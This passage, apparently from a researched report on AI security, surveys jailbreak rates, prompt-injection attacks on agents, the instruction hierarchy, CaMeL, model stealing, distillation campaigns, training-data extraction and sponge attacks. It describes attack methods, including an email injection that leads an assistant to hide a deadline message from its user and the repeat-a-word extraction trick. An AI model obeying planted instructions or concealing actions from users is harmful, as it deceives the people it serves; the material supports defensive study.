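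The Institute's results are compatible with FAR.AI's because the Institute's experts could adapt their attacks to each system, while FAR.AI used only attacks fixed in advance. In February 2026, researchers including members of the Institute published an automated attack on deployed classifiers. This attack is an example of the adaptive methods that Timm and colleagues left for later editions.

Newer models have since come out. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by a security company, listed the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds:

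| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Gray Swan also held a public contest in November, in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, and only about a quarter of the participants succeeded. Even at a rate of 0.3%, someone who made 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts were independent.

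Gray Swan's and FAR.AI's figures measure different things. A single successful attempt may yield one harmful answer, whereas a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a severity scale that accounts for such differences.

### Models that anyone can download

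All the models in FAR.AI's ranking run on their owners' servers, so every query passes through the owners' filters. Someone who downloads a model's weights (its parameters) can simply leave the filters out. According to the UK AI Security Institute, basic techniques also remove refusal training cheaply, and the developer cannot repair copies already on other people's computers. Such models are easy to misuse. Timm and colleagues, for example, used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a downloadable Chinese model, to write the harmful requests for FAR.AI's test.

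A company that offers a downloadable model to its customers can still add protection. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tests a defence that needs no training. The defence marks the user's text as data, reminds the model of its safety rules, and has the same model review its answer in a fresh context. The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on 300 harmful requests.

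| Defence | Success with fixed prompts | Success within ten adaptive attempts | Harmless prompts refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 9.6% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 19.6% |

The harmless prompts resembled harmful ones, so refusals would be rarer in ordinary use. Most of the attacker's gain came from trying again. An attacker who never saw the model's replies still succeeded on 41 of 100 sampled requests against the layered defence.

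Bayoumi and colleagues first tried to spare harmless users by applying the defence only to prompts that a classifier flagged as risky. The classifier failed to flag 116 of the 300 harmful requests, and these accounted for 73% of all successful attacks. Anthropic's probe is much better trained, but its design has the same limit, because no second classifier examines an exchange that the probe does not flag.

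Researchers have also tried to build protection into the weights, so that it survives further training by an attacker. The evidence for this tamper-resistant training is not encouraging so far, but O'Brien and colleagues trained models on filtered data, and these withstood such attacks much longer than models with earlier safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute considers data filtering promising, but finds it unclear how precisely it can remove harmful abilities while leaving useful ones intact.

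### Whether it is enough to raise the attacker's cost

A filter hides dangerous knowledge but leaves it in the model. Anyone who steals the weights gets that knowledge without the filter, and a software fault like the one in Anthropic's first trial can expose it to anyone. Ball and colleagues also proved that some models can defeat every efficient outside filter. Removing the knowledge would avoid these problems, but it would also take the knowledge away from vaccine developers, whereas a company can loosen a filter for people it has vetted.

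The usual reply is that a filter doesn't have to be perfect to be useful, because it makes attacks slower, more expensive and easier to notice. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a weapon that takes many steps to make. Suppose an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each step. For ten steps, the chance of getting all ten is

0.6^10 ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%

This calculation overstates how well the filter works. It assumes that the steps are independent, but a jailbreak that works for one question often works for related ones, which is why universal jailbreaks matter so much. It also assumes that the attacker gets only one try at each step.

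How much it helps to make a model more expensive to break depends on the attacker. Seven hours of expert work, or $14,000, would probably stop a lone amateur but is trivial for a state weapons programme. Attackers can also switch models, so as long as one of similar ability can be broken for $58, protecting the others does little to make the world safer, although it does keep those models from being used to cause the harm.

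The UK AI Security Institute makes the more modest argument that strong safeguards on the most capable models delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. Governments and companies can use this "adaptation buffer" to prepare, but it may be short, since the Institute estimates that downloadable models are only four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

A filter that is good enough for one model may also be too weak for its successor, which could give an attacker more help. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).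 This pause is separate from the delay in the headline, which concerns the training of Anthropic's next model. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, including safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei's quoted passage doesn't quantify the required standard or how far the classifiers fell short of it.

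## Tests of AI agents that read hostile content

The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in indirect prompt injection, which NIST also calls agent hijacking. If a chatbot without tools follows planted instructions, it can only give a bad answer, but an agent may be able to send messages, change files or spend money.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens. For an agent, the sequence usually starts with a system message, in which the developer sets rules and lists the available tools. The user's request comes next, followed by the model's replies and tool outputs, such as search results or emails. Special tokens separate these parts, but the model has no dedicated input for commands. It predicts the next token from the whole sequence, so a sentence in an email can influence it much as a sentence from the user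 can.

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The inbox contains a message about a contract deadline and a fake marketing email. The marketing email contains hidden instructions to mark the deadline message as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the assistant does both and gives the user a summary that looks normal. The assistant's log would show what happened, but such logs are often too long and complicated for people to check.

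### Training a model to rank instructions

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, compare a model that gives all instructions equal priority to a computer on which every program runs with full privileges. They propose training the model to rank instructions by source, with the system message first, then the user, then text from tools. The model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction that is consistent with the higher-ranked ones. For example, a bot that a developer has set up to sell cars should speak Spanish if a user asks, but it should ignore or refuse an instruction to sell a car for $1.

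The researchers made two kinds of training examples. For compatible instructions, they took a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish", split it into pieces and placed the pieces at different ranks. They trained the model to give the same answer as if the whole request had come from the developer. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to give the answer it would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranked text. They also trained a second model to write injections into search results, rewarding it when the injections misled the first model.

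Wallace and colleagues tested the method on GPT-3.5 Turbo and compared it with a copy that had the same general training but none of these examples. Resistance to attempts to extract the system message improved by 63%, the largest gain, and resistance to kinds of attack not included in the training improved by up to 34%. In two tests, the model also refused more harmless requests that were written to resemble attacks. It learned never to follow instructions from web pages or tools, which is a problem for users who want an agent to carry out installation steps from a web page. Wallace and colleagues still expected powerful attacks to succeed.

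A model trained this way depends on the surrounding program to label each piece of text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) reports that attackers have forged the markers of more privileged sources inside tool results. The training then helps the attacker, because the model gives more weight to text with those markers.

Simply stating the ranking in the system message worked much less well than training in 2024. Newer models respond better to such messages, at least under a simple attack. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers 11 downloadable models in a version of AgentDojo, the simulated workplace in which Nasr and colleagues tested defences. Every attack used the same planted message, which posed as the user. In half the tests, the developer's instructions included a short policy telling the agent to treat tool results as data. These are the attack success rates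 for five of the models, from 949 attacks each:

| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% | 0.5% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy only slightly reduced the models' ability to complete ordinary tasks. But similar defences had also looked strong against fixed attacks before Nasr and colleagues broke them with an automated search. Gray Swan later tested Beam with an automated attacker that could make up to 200 attempts per scenario. Single attempts at prompt injection rarely worked, but in the group of tests that included injection, the attacker succeeded at least once in most scenarios.

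OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to write prompt injections, then used them to train GPT-5.6, which OpenAI says became "highly resistant" to GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives figures from August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the developer. Attacks that hid instructions in outside content had average success rates of 2.94% to 3.77% across three versions of the model. As with adversarial training for images, low failure rates against the attacker used in training are weak evidence that the model would resist a different attacker.

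### CaMeL

The other family of defences assumes that the model may be fooled and restricts what the surrounding program lets it do. CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", is the best-known example. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in 2025, building on an idea of the programmer Simon Willison. It handles a request in five steps:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short Python program for the whole task.
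2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the results in variables, and the planning model never sees what they contain.
3. If the task involves understanding a text, the program passes it to a second, "quarantined" model that has no tools. The answer goes into another variable.
4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. It also keeps track of which values the program used to compute others.
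5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, the inputs and their labels, and allows or denies the call. Each policy is a small function that somebody wrote in advance.

For the request about urgent emails, the program might fetch the inbox, have the quarantined model pick out the urgent messages, and show the user a summary. No step marks messages as read, so the planted instructions cannot make the program do that. They might still cause the quarantined model to leave out the deadline message, and a policy would be very unlikely to block the resulting summary, since it only shows users their own mail. A safer program would have the quarantined model classify each email separately, so that the marketing email could affect only its own classification.

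The labels matter when an attacker changes the data but not the plan. Suppose a user asks the agent to send meeting notes to a colleague, and the program looks up the address in a shared document that an attacker has edited. The plan is still correct, but the notes would go to the attacker. A policy can stop this by checking whether the recipient is allowed to read the notes.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls CaMeL's main guarantee control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent can take only actions that appear in a program fixed by the user's request and other trusted information, such as the tool descriptions. Outside content may determine which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a new one. The guarantee doesn't depend on how persuasive the planted text is, because the model that writes the program never reads it. It does depend on a correct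 interpreter and honest tool descriptions. Protection against altered data depends on someone writing the right policies.

AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks in office work, messaging, banking and travel, and 35 attacker goals. The CaMeL defense stopped nearly all the attacks on this benchmark and completed a comparable share of the tasks, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). CaMeL reduced usefulness more when Peters-Gill and colleagues split the AgentDojo tools among several agents, though the strongest models lost less than GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On another benchmark, in which one agent delegates industrial tasks to four specialists, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The average loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

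Much of the loss occurs because the planning model has to write code before seeing the results that the code will handle. The researchers therefore had to add a description of each tool's output format. For some requests, such as "do what my manager's email asks", the agent cannot plan at all until it has read something.

### Several agents, each with CaMeL

The guarantee can also fail when agents pass work to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent could call a database agent and a notification agent. CaMeL protected all three, but without policies. They asked the system to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing the job applicants, and planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

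The database agent and the coordinator followed their plans. But the coordinator included the summary, with the planted instruction, in its message to the notification agent, which treats the coordinator as its user. The notification agent's planning model therefore read the attacker's text as a trusted request and wrote a program that sent both the Slack message and the email. A policy might not have helped, because the data had lost the labels showing its origin when it arrived as part of a request.

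Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that this weakness exists in any system where more than one agent can pass results along freely and any tool returns untrusted data. In such a system, some user request will let that data shape an agent's plan. Their fix gives each agent two inputs, one for trusted instructions and one for data that the agent's planning model can't see. The interpreter blocks anything derived from a tool result from entering the instruction input.

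In the multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded 36.1% of the time with no defence, 0.5% with CaMeL in each agent and 0% with the fix. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 24.6%, 0.4% and 0%. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks with no defence, so these static attacks are too weak to measure how well a current model is protected. The argument that untrusted text cannot reach a planning model is better evidence for the fix.

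### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

In March 2026, Dziemian and colleagues published the results of a public competition that produced stronger attacks. Over three weeks, 464 people competing for $40,000 in prizes made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. The agents used tools such as email and shopping services, worked on software, or operated a computer through screenshots. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply to the user.

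Participants carried out 8,648 successful attacks, including some against every model. The success rate per attempt was 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4.8% for Kimi K2 and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants successfully attacked Gemini in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds and Opus in 13. Attacks succeeded most often against agents with tools (4.8%), followed by computer-use agents (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%).

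Dziemian and colleagues describe these success rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn, because the test made attacks easier than they would be in the real world. Participants could read the whole conversation up to the point where their text would appear, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. A real attacker would have to guess, for example, which tools an assistant has or how it identifies the email to be hidden. The organisers also asked companies to switch off any filters around their models.

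Other features of the competition pushed the success rates down. Many participants were inexperienced, and their failed experiments count as attempts. Participants also chose which attempts to submit for judging, so a success that nobody submitted counts as a failure. A skilled attacker with the same information could probably succeed more often than average.

Dziemian and colleagues then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, but none that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, succeeded with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The weaknesses therefore seem to come partly from how developers generally train models to follow instructions.

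### Repeated attempts

A success rate of 0.5% sounds low, but attackers can try again. If 500 attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.005)^500 ≈ 0.92, or 92%

The attempts may not be independent, because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose an attack succeeds 1.5% of the time in a third of scenarios and never in the rest. The average is still 0.5%, but 500 attempts on a randomly chosen scenario have only about a 33% chance of succeeding at least once. The results for Opus 4.5 resemble this case, since no attack succeeded in 24 of 37 scenarios.

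VentureBeat reports results from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (a system card is a safety report that a developer publishes with a model). When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%, although 20 independent attempts at the single-attempt rate would almost certainly include a success. With safeguards, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

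Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. Attackers learn from failed attempts, and one who finds a working message can send it to thousands of users of the same assistant. But a company that notices the first hundred attempts may block the rest.

### Later rounds and newer models

Gray Swan has repeated the Arena with newer models, most recently in August 2026, according to Reflection AI. In November it was also running a three-week bounty for injections against agents inside their production software, which is closer to real conditions than testing a bare model with its filters off.

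System cards suggest that newer models are harder to hijack, but that safeguards still matter a great deal. In Anthropic's tests of agents that use a web browser, attacks without safeguards in place succeeded in 50.7% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% against Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Mythos Preview, according to VentureBeat's coverage of the May 2026 system card for Opus 4.8. Safeguards lowered the rate for Opus 4.8 to 0.5%. With safeguards on and the model's extended reasoning off, no attack succeeded in any of 129 environments.

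Models rank differently on different tests. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's injection benchmark, but scored between Opus 4.8 and the older Mythos Preview on Anthropic's coding and computer-use tests.

### Web agents and deceptive pop-ups

An attacker doesn't always need text that looks malicious. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) placed pop-ups on copies of ten real websites, with prompts for the agent to prove it was human, sign in again or allow notifications. The button led to a malicious download, a fake sign-in page or a permission-request page, but the screenshot didn't show the destination.

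One agent worked from screenshots alone, and the other also received a list of the page's buttons and links. An attack succeeded if the agent downloaded the file, typed into the sign-in form or granted the permission before a defence raised an alarm. The adaptive attacker was a language model that knew how the defence worked and could revise its pop-up over ten rounds, but had no access to the defence's parameters. It succeeded about 92% of the time on average across the 10 defences tested with the first agent and the 11 tested with the second.

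That average says little about how much the attacker gained by adapting. The original pop-ups already succeeded about 90% of the time with no defence, and most of the defences barely reduced this. Adapting made a large difference only against defences that had worked at first, as these results for the screenshot agent show:

| Defence | How it works | Original pop-ups | Adapted pop-ups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
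| None | | 92.0% | |
| WARD-2B | A trained model looks for malicious content | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard | Measures the screenshot's complexity and looks for phrases that urge an action | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | Checks each action against the user's task | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| In-context defence | Shows the agent examples of cautious reasoning | 36.9% | 69.8% |

The agents used Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model, so the rates may be much lower for the strongest commercial agents. But the adapted pages also worked on two other models, with 12 and 30 billion parameters, 84% to 95% of the time on average.

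Zhang and colleagues then retrained the WARD-2B detector on their attack pages. The retrained detector stopped every attack that used the original pop-ups, but its false-alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for the screenshot agent and to 76.7% for the other agent. They report no result for an attacker who adapts to the retrained detector.

Ranking instructions by source would be a doubtful defence here, because a request to sign in again looks like a normal part of using a website. CaMeL is also hard to apply, because a web agent usually has to see a page before deciding where to click. Blocking downloads and password entry in the browser would be simpler, and would have stopped two of the three kinds of attack regardless of the model's output. None of the users' tasks, such as finding the cheapest television or summarising the news, required either.

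### Whether training can be good enough

The case for relying on training is that it protects an agent in every task, including those nobody can plan in advance, and that attacks now succeed much less often. Employers already give email accounts to people who sometimes fall for fraudulent messages. If an agent falls for them less often than its user does, it would be odd to refuse to use it because of a small remaining risk.

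Unlike people, who differ from one another, all copies of a model have the same weaknesses, so a message that fools one copy will often fool thousands. The Arena's attacks also often worked on models from other companies. The measured rates cover only the attacks people have tried. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that developers need to build defences into the design of the whole system, and Peters-Gill and colleagues note that defences relying on a model's learned behaviour generally offer no hard guarantee.

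The evidence favours system design wherever a single failure would do serious harm, as with payments or confidential records, because a low average attack success rate is poor protection against someone who can keep trying. This approach makes agents less useful, although the loss seems to be shrinking as models get better at planning. Training is still needed for whatever the design lets through, such as a misleading summary from the quarantined model.

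For everyday assistants, a simpler compromise is to let a trained model work freely but have the program ask the user for approval before certain actions. Wallace and colleagues mention such approvals as a complement to training. Unlike CaMeL, this requires the designer to foresee which actions could do harm. The attack that hid the contract deadline included marking an email as read, and few designers would require approval for that.

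## Experiments on copying models, extracting their data and exhausting them

Every answer from a model reveals a little about its parameters, sometimes reveals part of its training data, and uses some of its owner's computing power. Anyone who can send enough queries can therefore try to copy the model, extract private text from it or overload it, without breaking into a computer. Copying and extraction threaten confidentiality, and overloading threatens availability.

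### Solving for a model's parameters

In 2016, several companies sold access to small models that returned a confidence value with each answer. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that these values can give the whole model away. In logistic regression, a common type of model, the confidence p for an input x is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)), which means that ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

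The attacker knows x and p, so each query gives one linear equation in the unknown weights w and constant b. A model with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 random queries are almost always enough to find them. Suppose a loan model has two inputs and returns 0.50 for (0, 0), 0.88 for (1, 0) and 0.27 for (0, 1). These three queries give log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), of about 0, 2 and −1, so the attacker learns that b is 0 and the weights are about 2 and −1.

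Decision trees, which sort an input through a series of simple questions, have no such equation. But different paths through a tree often end in different confidence values, so an attacker can change one feature of an input at a time and use the confidence value to detect when the path changes.

Tramèr and colleagues trained models in their own accounts at two commercial services and then copied them through the public interface. Each copy agreed with its original on every input they tested.

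| Service | Type of model | Training data | Queries | Seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Census records | 1,485 | 149 |
| BigML | Decision tree | Credit applications | 1,150 | 631 |
| BigML | Decision tree | Survey on steak | 4,013 | 2,088 |

The largest of these attacks would have cost about $20 at $5 per 1,000 queries, the highest rate quoted for BigML. Someone who has a copy of a model no longer has to pay for queries and, if the model is a spam or fraud filter, can use the copy to practise getting past it without being observed.

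### The last layer of a production language model

A large language model has far too many parameters, and too many nonlinear steps, for an attacker to solve for all of them this way. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, went after only the last layer. It turns h internal values, written g, into a score for each of the l tokens in the model's vocabulary:

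z = W·g, where W is a table of l × h weights

The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, while h, the width of the model, is usually a few thousand, so the lists of scores can vary in only h independent ways. If an attacker collects lists for many random prompts, the first h will normally be independent, and every later one will be a combination of those. The attacker can then find h by counting the independent lists. A standard matrix decomposition of the same lists recovers W, except that its columns remain mixed in an unknown way.

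No commercial service returned all the scores. OpenAI's returned the log probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and it also let users add a bias to the score of any token they chose. Carlini and colleagues added a large bias B to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five beside the usual favourite, R. A log probability y is a token's score minus an amount that is the same for every token, so that amount cancels:

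z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

Each query therefore revealed four scores relative to R. The researchers spent less than $20 to recover the last layers of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, which were 1,024 and 2,048 values wide. They measured only the width of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for about $200 and $800, and OpenAI confirmed the results. They estimated that copying the last layers of those models would have cost $2,000 and $8,000.

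Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer, and no immediate practical use for the layer it recovers. But the attack undermines the assumption that a company can keep every parameter secret just by keeping the model on its own servers.

### Copying by distillation

A competitor seldom needs a model's parameters to copy its abilities. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". The practice is common and often legitimate. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, gives the example of companies that make smaller versions of their own models. Distillation becomes an attack when the teacher's owner has forbidden it. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the student's abilities depend partly on how many answers the attacker can collect and how much computing power is available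 for training.

Just Security reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclosed large extraction campaigns in February 2026. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

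The reported numbers then grew. *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (Сизов [Syzov], 2026), a Ukrainian news report, puts Anthropic's September count at nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns. Anthropic attributed 151 million of them, from May to July, to Alibaba.

All these figures come from the companies, which compete with the firms they accuse, and outsiders cannot check the attributions without the companies' logs. The American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) name the same four firms, plus StepFun and Z.AI, in a joint advisory on distillation. That makes it more likely that the campaigns happened, though the agencies may have relied partly on the companies' information.

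It is harder to say how much the copying helped. The three agencies call distillation the core of these firms' development strategy. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the gains are very uneven, and largest for skills that a company can't yet train with its own methods.

The reasoning a model writes before its answer seems to be the most valuable material for copying it. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report by 许 (Xu) from October 2026, describes a test in which Anthropic trained student models on the output of Claude Opus 4.8. A student trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Hiding the full reasoning makes copying less effective, but a student can still learn a good deal from summaries.

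Anthropic returns its models' reasoning to customers only in encrypted form, and customers' programs send it back with the next message so that the model can continue. The reasoning can leak even if the encryption holds. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reports that attackers manipulated models into revealing their reasoning in a campaign that began in July 2026. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that outside researchers also recovered hidden reasoning through the interfaces of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

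### Training text in ordinary answers

A language model can best predict the next token of a telephone number or a licence notice by memorising it, so its parameters end up encoding some passages of training text. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) queried GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and recovered hundreds of these passages word for word. Some had appeared in only one training document. Larger models leaked more than smaller ones.

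Chatbots rarely recite memorised training text, because developers train them further to hold a conversation. Nasr and colleagues, in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), got around this by asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. After several hundred repetitions, the model began producing other text. Most of it was nonsense, but a small share of the outputs contained passages copied from the training data. The conversational training had therefore made memorised text harder to extract without removing it. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis that discusses the attack, reports that it made ChatGPT emit training text 150 times as often as in normal use.

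The same trick has worked less well on later models. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) cites results in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro drifted from the repeated word in 44% of 3,750 outputs, but only 0.35% of the tokens in the drifting text were verbatim training data. The paper describes the attack as prohibitively expensive, since an attacker would also have to work out which passages were real. GPT-5-mini kept repeating the word.

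The failure of one known attack is weak evidence that a model is safe, for the same reason as with jailbreaks. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, 2024) combined several prompts, model sizes and stages of training, and extracted up to twice as much training data as single attacks did. Small changes to a prompt brought out different passages. Removing duplicate documents before training, a common precaution, did not prevent the increase.

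### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what a finished model can reveal about any one training record. Let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and every set S of possible resulting models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Here ε measures the loss of privacy, not the size of a change to an input. The term δ is a tiny allowance for cases where the main bound fails. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, including a person's record makes any outcome at most about 11% more likely, because e^0.1 is about 1.11. Someone who studies the model will therefore learn almost nothing that depends on that record.

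If an attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient's record was in the training data, examining the model can raise that estimate to at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). This limit is 52% for an ε of 0.1, 73% for 1 and 99.97% for 8. At an ε of 8, the guarantee by itself therefore provides almost no protection, although actual attacks may achieve much less than the limit allows.

To train a neural network with differential privacy, engineers compute the gradient for each example separately, shorten any that exceed a fixed length, and add random noise to the total. No example can then move the parameters far enough to stand out from the noise. This takes extra computing power and lowers accuracy. Accuracy can fall most for rare cases, such as an unusual disease, because the model has few examples to learn from and the method limits the influence of each.

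Differential privacy's guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows the method, the model's parameters and every other training record. But it covers each record separately, and a secret may appear in several. If each document counts as a record and a telephone number appears in 20 of them, the exponent in the bound rises from ε for one document to 20ε for all 20 together. Differential privacy also does little to prevent distillation, which copies the general abilities that the training is supposed to preserve.

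### Sponge inputs and needless reasoning

The amount of computation a model does can vary greatly between inputs. Some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, and many of the values inside an image network are usually zero. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) explains that an attacker can cancel this saving by crafting a picture that makes more of the values non-zero. With language models, an attacker looks for text that breaks into more tokens or leads to a longer output.

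Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced such "sponge examples" in a 2021 paper. With white-box access to language models, they raised energy use and response time roughly 30-fold, according to *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026). With only black-box access to a commercial translation service, they used a single input to increase its response time from about a millisecond to several seconds. One of their methods needs no knowledge of the model, because it starts with random inputs and repeatedly keeps and varies those that use the most energy or time.

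A few such inputs can strain a service. If 1% of requests take 30 times as much computation as usual, the total load rises by 29%. If 10% do, it almost quadruples.

In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) moved the attack into training, so that the model does extra work on every input. An attacker who controlled only a few of the updates to a model could almost eliminate the savings from specialised chips. Cinà and colleagues tried to repair the affected models and concluded that repair may be too expensive for most users.

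Reasoning models are more vulnerable to this kind of attack because their output determines how long they work before answering. If a typical request takes 500 tokens of reasoning and the limit is 50,000, an attacker who pushes 1% of requests to the limit doubles the load. In 2025 Abhinav Kumar and colleagues hid decoy puzzles in web content that a reasoning model would read while answering a user's question. The models worked on the puzzles too, and could write more than ten times as many reasoning tokens, but still answered the question. The user would notice only the delay and perhaps a higher bill. The victim pays for the extra tokens, which an attacker would have to pay for when sending expensive requests directly.

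### How well the defences hold up

| Defence | Evidence against attackers who know about it | Cost to honest users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Returning labels without confidence values | Tramèr and colleagues still built copies that matched on over 99% of inputs, with up to 100 times as many queries | They cannot tell a confident answer from a guess |
| Refusing requests that combine score biases with log probabilities | Carlini and colleagues estimate that their attack becomes ten times as expensive | They lose one way to control and inspect outputs |
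| Rate limits | Weak if the attacker has many accounts | Heavy users have to wait |
| Detecting suspicious query patterns | Researchers have often bypassed published detectors | Some get blocked by mistake |
| Compute caps | The limit per request holds whatever the input | Hard questions may go unanswered |
| Differential privacy | Proof, for a stated ε and δ | Lower accuracy |

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them. Removing the bias feature would stop the attack in its published form, but some developers use the feature to keep a model's output in a required format. Adding enough noise to the scores would also work, but it would make the scores less useful.

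Attackers can get around per-account rate limits by using many fake accounts. Anthropic found one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fake accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary customers' requests. A provider could instead count queries across all accounts, but Carlini and colleagues point out that pooling everyone's queries creates a privacy risk.

A compute cap is the most dependable defence against exhaustion because ordinary software enforces it, so no input can make the model exceed it. An attacker can still send many requests that each stay just below the cap. A low cap can also make some models more vulnerable to attacks hidden in text, because it limits the longer reasoning that has helped them resist such attacks.

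Companies have tested their defences against distillation on real attackers, who adapt. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that its defences cut the data harvested by 90% to 99%. However, Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so a distiller who found an unnoticed route would make the defence look more effective than it is. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that, in an internal OpenAI test, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra.

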